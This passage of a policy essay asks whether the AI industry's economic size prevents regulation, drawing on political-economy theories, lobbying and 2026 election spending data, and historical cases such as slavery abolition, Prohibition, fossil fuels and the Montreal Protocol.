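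Kenneth Oye and James Maxwell applied this thinking to pollution in *Self-Interest and Environmental Management* (1994). Firms fight a rule that only costs them money, but they may support one that also creates a market for them. Maxwell and Briscoe later called the resulting alliances coalitions of "the green and the greedy", and thought they were often possible because firms in the same industry seldom gain or lose equally from a rule. Different industries can split in the same way, as car makers and additive makers did over lead. On this theory, resistance depends on whether firms have something profitable to sell once the rule applies.

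### Governments that need investment

Charles Lindblom's *Politics and Markets* (1977) describes how business can influence government without lobbying. In a market economy, private firms decide how much to invest and whom to employ. Officials cannot order them to invest, yet voters blame officials when growth stops. Governments therefore avoid frightening investors, even if no investor has complained. This is structural dependence, and it should rise with an industry's share of the economy.

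The claim that AI is too large to restrain relies on Lindblom's mechanism more than on any other, because it is the only one discussed here in which total size matters directly. The American build-out, at perhaps 1.5% to 2.2% of output, is large enough that a president would worry about losing it.

But American business was just as important to the economy around 1970, when Congress passed the Clean Air Act and other laws that industry disliked. The political scientist David Vogel made this objection in *Fluctuating Fortunes* (1989). He found that business lost most often when the public took prosperity for granted, and regained influence when the economy weakened later in the 1970s. On that evidence, dependence on AI would protect the industry most when little else in the economy was growing.

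### Owners fighting for survival

*Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (Colgan, Green and Hale, 2021) describes climate politics as a contest between owners of assets that speed up climate change, such as fossil-fuel plants, and owners of assets that climate change threatens, such as coastal property. As warming and climate policy advance, each side can lose some or all of what it owns. The paper calls the contest "existential" because some assets would end up worthless.

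On this theory, resistance rises with exposure, which is far higher for Anthropic than it was for DuPont. Resistance also depends on how long the assets last. A power station can earn money for forty years, but AI chips have much shorter lives, so a slow phase-down would strand few of them. Developers would therefore fight mainly to protect the profit they expect from future models.

The theory also implies that owners whose assets are threatened by climate change will organise, but the evidence for this is weaker, and having a lot to lose is evidently not enough to make people act. van ‘t Klooster and Hochstenbach (2026) point out that ski resorts have rarely become centres of climate activism, and that highly exposed coastal American states keep voting for politicians who deny climate change. Banks and insurers continue to finance fossil fuels even though they stand to lose from climate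 damage.

| Theory | Resistance rises with | Effect of total size |
|---|---|---|
| Olson | Concentration | Matters only up to a threshold |
| Stigler, Peltzman and Becker | Firms' net loss from the rule | Can raise the stakes on both sides |
| Lindblom | Share of the economy | Direct |
| Oye and Maxwell | Exposure, if firms have no profitable substitute | None |
| Colgan and colleagues | Exposure | None, unless it makes owners more dependent |

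### What political money buys

In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock observed that the industries with the most to gain or lose did not spend heavily on politics. They would have done so if large stakes produced proportionate resistance. *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) updated his observation with figures from around 2000.

| Industry | Campaign contributions in the 2000 election | Government money at stake |
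|---|---|---|
| Defence contractors | $13.2 million | $134 billion of contracts |
| Oil and gas | $33.6 million | $1.7 billion of energy subsidies |
| Crop producers and processors | $3.3 million | $22.1 billion of loans and price supports |
| Dairy producers | $1.3 million | Almost $1 billion of price supports |

Defence contractors gave about one cent in political contributions for every $100 of contracts. Firms would give far more if contributions bought policy at that price, but 40% of the 500 largest American companies had no political action committee, the legal means of making such contributions. Only 4% of committees' contributions to congressional candidates came near the $10,000 limit.

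Ansolabehere and his co-authors concluded that most campaign giving resembles charity more than investment. About 21 million people gave an average of $115, far too little to buy a favour. Even top executives at 12 large corporations gave only about 0.05% of their pay, close to the share of national income that went to campaigns.

They also reviewed nearly 40 studies of whether contributions change votes in Congress. In three out of four tests, the money had no statistically significant effect or appeared to move votes away from what the donors wanted. They then analysed the scores from 0 to 100 that the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, gave members of the House between 1978 and 1994. In a simple comparison, an extra $60,000 from corporations was associated with a change of at most two points, while replacing a Democrat with a Republican moved the score by more than 30. When they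 compared each member's scores across years, the effect of money disappeared.

One of the studies they cite found a much larger effect. It estimated that in a 1985 House vote, $192,000 from the sugar industry saved a subsidy worth more than $5 billion to producers over five years. Sugar prices are a narrow subject that few voters follow, so a small sum may have more influence there than in a public fight over AI. Studies of votes also miss bills that lobbyists stop before a vote. Since a 2010 Supreme Court ruling, companies have been able to spend unlimited amounts on elections independently of candidates, so the older results are a weaker guide to 2026.

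Lobbying is a better test, because interest groups spend more on it than on contributions. The largest study is *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and four other political scientists. They picked 98 national policy issues at random, whereas most earlier work had examined a few famous disputes. They conducted more than 300 interviews and collected information on over 1,200 organisations (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, *Does Money Buy Power?*, 2007). They then followed each issue for four years.

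About 60% of the lobbying campaigns failed to change policy, and resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure. The side with more money, staff or lobbyists won only about half the time, partly because rich and poor groups often worked together and partly because heavy lobbying by one side tended to provoke the other. Support from officials already inside government helped more than money did.

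In one case, phone companies wanted to abolish a 3% tax on telephone bills. Nearly 100 groups supported them and nobody organised against them. The House passed the bill in 2000 with two votes against. The Senate leadership put other business first, the budget surplus vanished the following year, and the bill died.

These findings are strong evidence that the richer side can't simply buy the policy it wants, but weaker evidence that wealth brings no advantage. The study measured attempts to change policy, and current law already reflects earlier victories by wealthy groups, who need only defend it. "It's not that money doesn't matter," Baumgartner told Endeavors, a University of North Carolina magazine. Few of the 98 issues threatened a whole industry's survival, so the findings are a weaker guide to a fight on the scale of a permanent ban on superintelligence. In *"Lobbying and Policy Change"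 20 years later*, Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues revisit the same issues to ask whether the findings still hold.

Because blocking a new law is easier than passing one, existing law can help either side in AI policy. Developers who oppose a general limit need only block it, while those who want Congress to remove state laws have to get a bill passed.

### Lobbying on AI

Washington lobbyists received a record sum of almost $130 million for work on AI in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Fourth-quarter income was 38% higher than a year earlier. Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that spending rose again in the third quarter of 2026, as both parties criticised the industry.

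What each company spends on lobbying does not correspond to its size. The table shows federal lobbying spending in the second quarter of 2026, from Issue One's *Lobbying disclosures reveal Big Tech spends more than $226,000 per day*.

| Company | Lobbying, April to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | Nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | About $3 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million |
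| Nvidia | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million |

Nvidia is far larger than Anthropic, yet it spent less on lobbying, and only about a fifth as much as Meta. Meta was also the biggest spender among large technology firms in the third quarter, at $5.9 million, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). Its lobbyists also deal with social media, so its total overstates how much it spends on AI lobbying. Nvidia may spend less because it has less need of lobbyists. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was invited to President Trump's state dinner for Xi Jinping in September, the kind of access Lindblom's theory would predict.

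Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, but its second-quarter spending was still less than two cents for every $100 of revenue. Developers' exposure to different risks seems to explain what they lobby about better than it explains how much they spend. In *OpenAI, Anthropic surge to record lobbying spending ahead of midterms*, the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer describes them as "two companies with different exposure buying down different risks". He says Anthropic concentrates on export controls and safety standards, while OpenAI puts more effort into copyright, energy and infrastructure.

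### The 2026 election

AI developers, their executives and their investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). A rule imposing a 60–90 day wait would cost the industry $29 billion on the low estimate, so spending $180 million against it would pay off if that made the rule about 0.6 percentage points less likely. Tullock's puzzle therefore applies to AI too. The spending against regulation was even smaller than the total suggests, because much of the money came from people who wanted stricter rules.

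Most of the money went through super PACs, committees that may spend without limit on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future started in August 2025 to discourage regulation, with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A rival network, Public First, supports tighter rules. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave Public First $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit linked to the network on condition that the money did not go to elections.

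The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, a Democrat, in a single New York contest. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million opposing him, which implies that his supporters spent about $13 million. Bores still lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, so Leading the Future defeated Bores without securing the policy it wanted.

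Hashim and Irwin (2026) found in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that by October the group had reported no new donations for a quarter and had spent only $28.4 million in total. Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million donation after OpenAI staff objected, and a spokesman for Conway said Conway regretted giving. None of the theories above would have predicted that employees, many of whom hold shares in OpenAI, would help stop a campaign against regulating it.

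Leading the Future then entered one competitive race in the general election, for a Senate seat in South Carolina. AI groups spent nearly $4.1 million there to help the Republican, Darline Graham, but she lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", as Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

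Public First had an interest in that reading, and the results warrant more caution. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted twelve competitive races in which crypto or AI groups had spent heavily and a winner was known the next morning. The side they backed lost nine of them. But AI groups supplied only about $7 million of the roughly $75 million spent on those losing campaigns. Cryptocurrency firms supplied the rest, including $64 million in Ohio.

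Democrats also won almost everywhere, in what may be their best result since the 1970s, so most Republicans in close races would have lost whoever paid for their advertisements. Pro-regulation groups benefited from the same swing. Public First spent $600,000 against a Republican in Colorado, who lost, but it had also put $960,000 into the primary campaign of a Republican in Alabama, who lost too. The election showed that a few million dollars could not outweigh a national swing, but it was a poor test of whether $100 million could change a law in a calmer year.

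Accounts differ on how much AI itself mattered to voters. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories partly to anxiety about AI and technology. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a national poll in which fewer than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres as the most important issue for their vote. In another poll, 3% called AI the country's most important problem. But technology and AI ranked sixth among topics in Democrats' advertising, so campaigns evidently thought the subject could sway some voters.

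### State laws and the White House accord

The attempt to override state AI laws is a better test of the industry's power than the election, because industry groups and the White House both wanted it. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year freeze on enforcing such laws as part of a budget bill. Several of the largest technology companies favoured it, while Amodei publicly opposed it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze from the bill. An attempt to revive it through the annual defence bill also failed, and in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court.

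The size and concentration of the industry's stake should have helped it here. But it was trying to change the law, which Baumgartner's results suggest is hard for anyone. State governments, children's charities and some Republicans also defended the states' right to regulate. By October 2026 Hashim and Irwin judged that overriding state laws without an equivalent federal standard had become untenable. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in November a Democratic congresswoman, Lori Trahan, redrafted the leading federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, to set a minimum standard for AI laws. At the same time, California was proposing emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside laboratories.

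Trump's position changed less than the politics around it. When the heads of the leading developers called for a slowdown in September, he wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*. Two weeks later he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. Reuters reported in December that six of the companies, including Nvidia and Meta, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

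The accord shows that a president who wants rapid growth in AI will accept some restraint. But audits and safety teams don't delay any products, so almost none of the AI stake was at risk and nobody had much reason to resist. A stricter test will come if Congress passes a law that can stop a model's release. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects such a law early in 2027, partly because he thinks AI companies will soften their opposition to avoid angering the new Congress. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, expect the Democratic majority to divide over what the law should contain.

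### Why some developers asked for limits

Amodei and other leaders of AI companies say they want limits because the technology is dangerous. The opposing explanation is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to suit itself. David Sacks made that charge against Amodei's November plan, according to Axios. Hashim and his colleagues cite a September poll in which 60% of voters thought AI executives were telling the truth about real dangers.

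Stigler's theory lends the charge some support. If a law required testing that cost every developer $50 million a year, Anthropic would spend 0.1% of its revenue on it, while a rival with sales of $200 million would spend 25%. A general slowdown could also ease the price competition that threatens the leaders' margins. Anthropic also lobbies for limits on chip exports, which hold back its Chinese competitors.

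Some of Anthropic's actions don't fit the charge well. A law that covered only the most capable models would not apply to small rivals. The proposed wait before a stronger model can help build the next one would bind the leading developer first, giving others time to catch up. Anthropic also opposed the freeze on state laws, even though the freeze would have saved it the expense of following many different rules. And it has delayed its own training when no law slowed its rivals. Only concern for safety easily explains that decision, although the delay was short and came soon after a share sale that raised tens of billions of dollars.

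Both motives can operate in the same company, as at DuPont, which wanted a treaty but resisted a fast timetable. A useful check is how a developer responds to a proposal that would hurt it more than its competitors. If Anthropic supported a power to block models but withdrew that support when one of its own models was blocked, the capture explanation would look much stronger.

The industry's division matters more to the claim about size than the motive does. Laws on AI now have wealthy supporters as well as wealthy opponents, much like the mixed coalitions in Baumgartner's study, where having more money predicted very little. White notes that the industry's factions disagree about which election results were victories. A limit that threatened all developers equally, such as a permanent ban, would probably reunite them.

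### Opponents that growth creates

As an industry grows, more people have a reason to defend it, but more also have a reason to oppose it. If each data centre upset 5,000 households, a hundred would upset half a million, even if the number of companies building them stayed the same. Opposition could also grow faster than the industry, because one data centre hardly affects a region's power supply, but dozens can raise everyone's electricity bills.

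In November 2026, voters passed more than 30 local and state measures to restrict data centres, according to Hashim, and Goldman Sachs warned investors that temporary bans might affect about 45% of the capacity that companies planned to add in the United States. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thinks anger over data centres helped Democrats in important races. Technology shares fell that week as investors worried about slower construction. If the AI industry had been much smaller and had rented space in existing buildings, these voters would have had no new data centres to restrict.

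Olson's theory helps explain why this opposition organised when others did not. In a poll that Hashim and his colleagues cite, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, but each of them shares that danger with everyone else and can do little about it alone. A data centre's noise, land use and demand for water fall on one community, whose residents know one another and can often force a local vote. Nuclear power met the same kind of local opposition at individual plants.

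Fears about jobs and financial losses are more widely spread. In their campaigns, Democrats linked AI to unemployment and corruption, and attacked Republicans for supporting what they described as $80 billion in tax breaks for data-centre developers. Senator Elizabeth Warren said Anthropic's share sale could leave Americans "holding the bag if the AI bubble bursts". As pension funds and lenders put more money into AI, more people share her concern, but the same people would also lose money if a strict rule caused AI investments to fall. Financial exposure can therefore turn savers against risky growth or against restraint, depending on which they think is more likely to hurt them.

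AI's growth also wins supporters among construction workers, suppliers and towns that collect taxes from data centres. Nobody has measured whether AI gains supporters or opponents faster as it grows. The 2026 results suggest that opponents were gaining in places where people could vote directly on a data centre. Nationally, concern was widespread but seldom decided a vote.

The opposition that size creates is also directed at data centres, whereas safety campaigners are concerned with research on more capable models. A town that bans a data centre protects its own power supply, but the developer may build in another state or abroad, and research can continue on the chips already in place. If enough towns refused, computing capacity would become scarce, and companies that already owned data centres could charge more for it, much as CFC producers expected to profit from their quotas. Some of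 the largest AI companies might then accept a limit on construction more readily than a limit on research.

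## Testing the rule against larger industries

People cite CFCs, leaded petrol and nuclear power in arguments about AI because governments or companies restrained them. Three cases chosen for that reason cannot show that small size made restraint possible, because they leave out small industries that went unrestrained and large ones that were restrained.

### The selection problem

Suppose people demand limits on 100 industries, 80 small and 20 large, and governments restrain half of each group. Size then has no effect on whether an industry is restrained. But 40 of the 50 restrained industries are small, so three picked at random have about an even chance of all being small. Someone who saw only those three could easily conclude that only small industries can be restrained.

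The three cases themselves don't fit the pattern well. Leaded petrol was still a very small business in January 1926, when the Surgeon General's committee found no good grounds for a ban. Nuclear electricity probably made up a larger share of American output in 1984 than AI sales do now.

A better test adds activities with large economic stakes, such as slavery, alcohol and fossil fuels, which had different outcomes. These are also famous cases, so they cannot show how often large industries escape restraint. But a single counterexample among them is enough to disprove the claim that a large stake makes restraint impossible.

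| Activity | Financial stake | Share of a year's output | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slavery, British colonies, 1833 | £20 million paid to owners | About 5% of Britain's | Abolition with compensation |
| Slavery, United States, 1860 | $3.1 billion market value | About 70% of US | Abolition through war |
| Alcohol, United States, 1910 | Nearly $600 million of sales | About 1.7% of US | Ban in 1920, repeal in 1933 |
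| Oil, world, 2025 | About $2.6 trillion of sales | About 2% of world | Limits on some uses |

The slavery figures are stocks and the others are yearly flows, so the two pairs are not directly comparable.

### Slavery in the British colonies

The slavery figures measure owners' financial interest. They omit the losses of the people whose freedom was at issue, more than 800,000 in the British colonies and nearly 4 million in the United States. Researchers whose work Chicago Booth summarises roughly estimated those losses for the United States at $420 a year per enslaved person, seven times the $60 a year that each person's enslavement generated. After subtracting the $60, the total annual loss was equal to about 35% of American output in 1860.

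In August 1833 Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire and granted slave owners £20 million. That equalled 41% of the government's total spending that year, which was £48.8 million according to Full Fact's *This is what we know about the government loan*. HM Treasury (2018) gives about 40%.

Borrowing made the sum manageable. A group of financiers led by Nathan Rothschild and Moses Montefiore lent £15 million, and the government issued the other £5 million to owners as interest-paying stock (Anson and Bennett 2022, *The collection of slavery compensation, 1835–43*). Those owners soon sold nearly all of the stock for cash.

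The £20 million was less than the owners' full claim. *Damon’s Case and the Meaning of British Antislavery* explains that the law made up the difference with forced labour, called apprenticeship, by the people it was supposed to free. Those who had worked in the fields were to work 40.5 hours a week without pay until 1840. Apprenticeship ended early, in 1838, according to The National Archives' *1833 abolition of slavery act and compensation claims*.

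Draper's *The Price of Emancipation* uses the compensation records to show that slave-ownership was widespread in parts of the landed gentry and common in several fashionable towns. Historians had previously thought that slave-owners were a narrow group of merchants defending a lost cause. Draper considers compensation central to ending slavery. Thousands of Britons claimed the money once the government offered it.

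Compensation explains why slave owners gave way better than it explains why Parliament acted. A mass campaign had demanded abolition for years, and enslaved people in Jamaica had staged a major rebellion in 1831–32. Britain also maintained expensive and controversial naval patrols against slave ships. According to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), Gwee and Tan studied parliamentary votes on ending the patrols and found that members supported the patrols mainly because they opposed the slave trade on principle.

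The same share of American output today, about 5%, would be $1.6 trillion, roughly the value investors put on Anthropic's existing shares in early December 2026. So a government could conceivably buy out one leading AI developer, but buying out the whole industry would take a far larger share of output than Britain paid.

### Slavery in the United States

The economic historians Williamson and Cain put the market value of enslaved people in 1860 at $3.059 billion, nearly half of all Southern wealth. The economist Bourne puts it at $3.1 billion to $3.6 billion. Estimates of its share of all American wealth run from 12% in Essential Civil War Curriculum's *Causes, Costs and Consequences* to 19% based on the regional totals that Williamson and Cain use. Relative to economic output, slaveholders' claim on enslaved people was more than ten times as large as everything the four big cloud companies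 have ever spent on long-lived assets.

Like a share price, the market value of enslaved people depended on expected income and on the law. Bourne reports that the average price of a young enslaved man in New Orleans fell from $1,381 in 1861 to $1,116 in 1862, as buyers began to doubt that slavery would survive the war. By the end of the war, prices were a small fraction of their 1860 level. The owners' stake was largest when they felt most secure, and the threat of abolition itself destroyed part of it.

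Compensation on the British model would have been very hard for the United States to finance. According to the historian Ransom, the economist Claudia Goldin estimated that buying the freedom of everyone enslaved there in 1860 would have cost about $2.7 billion. That was more than 40 times the federal government's annual spending, whereas Britain's payment was less than half of its own government's annual spending. Spreading the cost over 25 years would still have tripled federal spending. Ransom adds that even people who wanted to end slavery were unwilling to pay so much.

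The war cost more, with direct costs that Goldin and Frank Lewis put at $6.6 billion, including military spending, destroyed property and an economic value for the dead and wounded. The Union army, which included many formerly enslaved soldiers, made emancipation effective in the South by winning the war, and the owners there received no compensation. The economic stake in slavery, the largest of any case considered here, did not prevent abolition, but it helped make a peaceful settlement much harder.

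This comparison seems to support a weaker claim, that a larger stake makes restraint more costly. But the slave owners' political power differed too. Most people who lived in Britain's slave colonies had no vote for Parliament. In the United States, 15 of the 33 states allowed slavery in 1860, enough to block any constitutional amendment.

The District of Columbia and Delaware help separate the effect of money from that of politics. In 1862 Congress abolished slavery in the District, which it governed directly, and paid loyal owners $300 for each person freed, according to Econlib's *Slavery Compensation and the Limits of Economics*. Delaware had only 1,798 enslaved people in 1860, by Bourne's figures. President Lincoln proposed paying their owners about $700,000, or $400 a person, but his supporters could not get enough votes in the state legislature. Slavery continued there until the Thirteenth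 Amendment abolished it nationally in December 1865. Delaware's owners had little money at stake by national standards, and the federal government offered to compensate them, so financial loss cannot be the main reason the plan failed. Many white residents opposed abolition because they feared racial equality.

Some restrictions made owners richer. Bourne notes that several Southern slaveowners supported the ban on importing enslaved people, which took effect in 1808, because it raised the price of those they already held. CFC producers later expected a similar gain from production quotas.

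### Alcohol and the federal budget

American makers of beer, spirits and wine had $771.5 million of capital in 1910, or 4.16% of all manufacturing capital, according to *The Liquor Industry and Industrial Efficiency* (Ivey, 1913). Their products sold for nearly $600 million a year, or about 1.7% of national output. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined sales of about $100 billion would be only about 0.3% of American output today, even if all their customers were American.

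The alcohol figure needs adjusting in both directions. It includes a large amount of federal tax, which the makers collected but could not keep, and leaves out what saloons added to the price. The industry employed only 0.9% of manufacturing workers, so it was far more important to investors and the government than to factory workers.

Many states had banned alcohol before the federal government did. Between 1906 and 1912 the number of ordinary retail liquor dealers fell by more than 27,000, which Ivey attributes mostly to state bans, local limits and high licence fees. But output of spirits rose by about 9% in those years and output of beer by 15%, because producers expanded in states that still allowed them to operate. A developer does much the same when it moves a data centre out of a town that opposes it.

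The government's own financial stake in alcohol was the largest obstacle to a national ban. Boudreaux and Pritchard calculate in *The Price of Prohibition* that liquor taxes supplied about a third of federal revenue for several decades before the First World War. They argue that Congress could not afford Prohibition until it had another source of money.

The income tax, which began in its modern form in 1913, provided that source. It raised $125 million in 1916, $360 million in 1917 and $2.3 billion in 1918, when it supplied almost two-thirds of federal revenue. In October 1917 Congress passed the law behind the largest increase, and two months later it proposed the Eighteenth Amendment, which banned the manufacture and sale of alcohol from January 1920.

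The timing fits the explanation, but the war complicates it. The war led Congress to raise income tax, and it also strengthened the case for Prohibition, because brewers used scarce grain and many had German names. Replacement revenue probably made a national ban affordable, but the votes came from the temperance movement, which had already won many state campaigns.

The Eighteenth Amendment gave alcohol producers a year after ratification to wind down, but no compensation. The Supreme Court had already ruled in *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887) that a state could close a brewery without paying its owner. The alcohol industry was larger relative to the economy than today's AI developers are, and it still lost its main legal market.

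Prohibition lasted less than 14 years. During the Depression, income tax receipts fell by 60% between 1930 and 1933, after adjusting for inflation. The Democratic platform of 1932 called for repeal "to provide therefrom a proper and needed revenue". A leading supporter of repeal in the House later said that repeal would have taken at least ten more years without the revenue argument. Liquor taxes rose from 2% of federal revenue in 1933 to 13% by 1936.

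Some wealthy supporters hoped for more. Pierre du Pont, who chaired both DuPont and General Motors, thought liquor taxes could raise enough to justify abolishing income and corporation taxes, according to Okrent's *No Closing Time for Income Taxes*. Congress kept both taxes but lowered income tax rates for most people who paid it.

Revenue was not the only reason for repeal. A history reproduced by the Schaffer Online Library of Drug Policy describes how large numbers of women, lawyers and veterans joined the campaign after 1928, which made it harder to dismiss as a cause for drinkers and businessmen. Boudreaux and Pritchard accept that public opinion helped but doubt that it would have been enough on its own, because legislatures often leave unpopular laws in place if nobody enforces them strictly.

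By 1933 the legal liquor industry had shrunk too much for its remaining sales to explain the repeal of Prohibition, but the government wanted the tax revenue that a revived industry could provide. This kind of structural dependence can return after a ban if the replacement revenue falls short. The federal government does not yet depend on AI developers in this way. Even a tax that took all of OpenAI's and Anthropic's sales would bring in the equivalent of only about 2% of federal revenue, although taxes on chip makers and investors' gains add to the government's financial stake in AI.

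### Fossil fuels

Fossil fuels provide about four-fifths of the world's energy. The world uses about 100 million barrels of oil a day, which at $70 a barrel costs about $2.6 trillion a year. That is about 26 times the sales of OpenAI and Anthropic, not counting coal and gas. Power stations, vehicles, pipelines and heating systems are worth many trillions of dollars more.

Jehn emphasises how much companies depend on a product more than the size of the industry. CFCs were one product among many for the companies that made them, but most fossil-fuel companies would have little left to sell without fossil fuels. Restrictions on fossil fuels are also harder to enforce. The Montreal Protocol's members could refuse to import refrigerators that contained CFCs, whereas almost every traded product takes fossil fuel to make.

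Attempts to limit all fossil fuels at once have often failed. The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. In 2009 a bill to cap American emissions passed the House by seven votes, but the Senate never voted on it. France abandoned a planned fuel-tax increase in 2018 after mass protests. World coal use reached a record in 2024.

Sunstein's comparison of the Montreal and Kyoto Protocols helps to explain the American decision on Kyoto. He cites an estimate that Kyoto would have cost the United States $325 billion, about 15 times the expected cost of the Montreal Protocol, and brought the country benefits of only $12 billion. The larger cost fits the claim about size. But Kyoto's expected benefits to Americans were also far below its cost, while Montreal's were far above, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of size.

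Limits have worked better where buyers had a cheap substitute. Coal produced about 40% of Britain's electricity in 2012. The government then raised the price of carbon emissions, and power companies switched to gas and wind. Britain closed its last coal-fired power station in 2024.

In the United States, coal's share of electricity fell from about half in 2005 to less than a fifth by 2023, mainly because shale gas became cheap. The coal industry successfully resisted President Obama's plan to cut power-station emissions by 32% from their 2005 level by 2030. The Supreme Court suspended the plan and the next administration repealed it before it took effect, but power companies still reached the target by 2019.

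Germany gave its coal industry both time and compensation. A 2020 law set 2038 as the latest date for ending coal power and offered €4.35 billion to the owners of mines and power plants for lignite, a low-grade coal. The long timetable reduced the value of what the owners would lose, and public money covered part of the rest.

These cases suggest that substitutes matter more than the total size of the fossil-fuel industry, which was just as large when governments failed to limit other uses. However, the easier cases within fossil fuels also tended to be smaller. Coal is a smaller business than oil, and few people in Britain still worked in coal mining by 2012.

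### Was Montreal unusually easy?

The dispute over the Montreal Protocol as a precedent involves similar differences. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Dlal praised the treaty as a great example of international cooperation. One commenter called it a poor guide to harder problems, because the CFC industry was concentrated and substitutes were easy to find. Another replied that countries still had to agree, and that the leading AI developers are also few and all in one country, so a short pause would not be especially hard to arrange. The second commenter did not recommend a pause or expect one to make AI safe.

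This comparison with AI is right that the industry is concentrated, but it is too optimistic about where the companies are, because an American pause would leave out serious Chinese competitors. A treaty among a few governments could still cover most of the industry, as one did for CFCs.

The argument about substitutes is stronger, but it relies partly on hindsight. DuPont's substitutes became worth developing only once a binding limit looked likely, so regulation was part of the reason the problem was easy. Existing AI models are only a partial equivalent, since their sales alone would not give investors the growth they expect.

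The Montreal Protocol's phase-out of methyl bromide was harder and is cited less often. Farmers used this poisonous, ozone-damaging gas to sterilise soil for crops such as strawberries. American growers lobbied for exemptions wherever a ban would cause "significant market disruption", and Jehn reports that this delayed the phase-out by several years, although research suggested that the gas was fairly easy to replace. The growers had a much smaller stake than the users of refrigeration, but a small industry with determined supporters could still delay restraint under a treaty famous for its success.

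### How representative the famous cases are

Matthijs Maas's survey of technological restraint, mentioned at the start, also appeared on Verfassungsblog as *Paths Untaken* (2022). Maas argues that abandoned projects leave little trace, so people underestimate how often restraint happens. For example, the weapons that states built are much better known than Edward Teller's proposed bomb, which would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

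His list of abandoned projects is long and varied. Governments considered or began roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The Soviet Union cancelled an early computer network, and the United States gave up nuclear-powered aircraft. In the early 1990s the American military's research agency ended a ten-year programme to build "machines that think".

The survey shows that CFCs and a few other products are not the only examples of restraint, but it also has a selection problem. Maas collected technologies that people delayed or abandoned, without a matching list of those they pursued, so his cases cannot show how often restraint succeeds. Some of them were not deliberate restraint. English investors, for example, avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

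The list is also a weak test of the claim about money. Most of the weapons and state projects on it had no customers or shareholders. Governments gave up military advantage or prestige, which could matter more to them than an industry's sales, but they did not have to overcome companies defending an existing business. Maas finds that projects often ended because of cost, doubts about feasibility or bureaucratic quarrels, and that treaties, public opinion or concern about risk was decisive in only a few cases.

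Maas doesn't expect restraint on AI to be easy. He identifies three features that helped actors to hold back on their own: a long period of development without profitable products, control by a single institution, and public aversion. In 2022 he judged all three weak or absent for AI. The first two are still weak or absent, because several competing companies already earn billions of dollars from intermediate products. Public aversion has grown considerably, as the votes against data centres in November 2026 showed.
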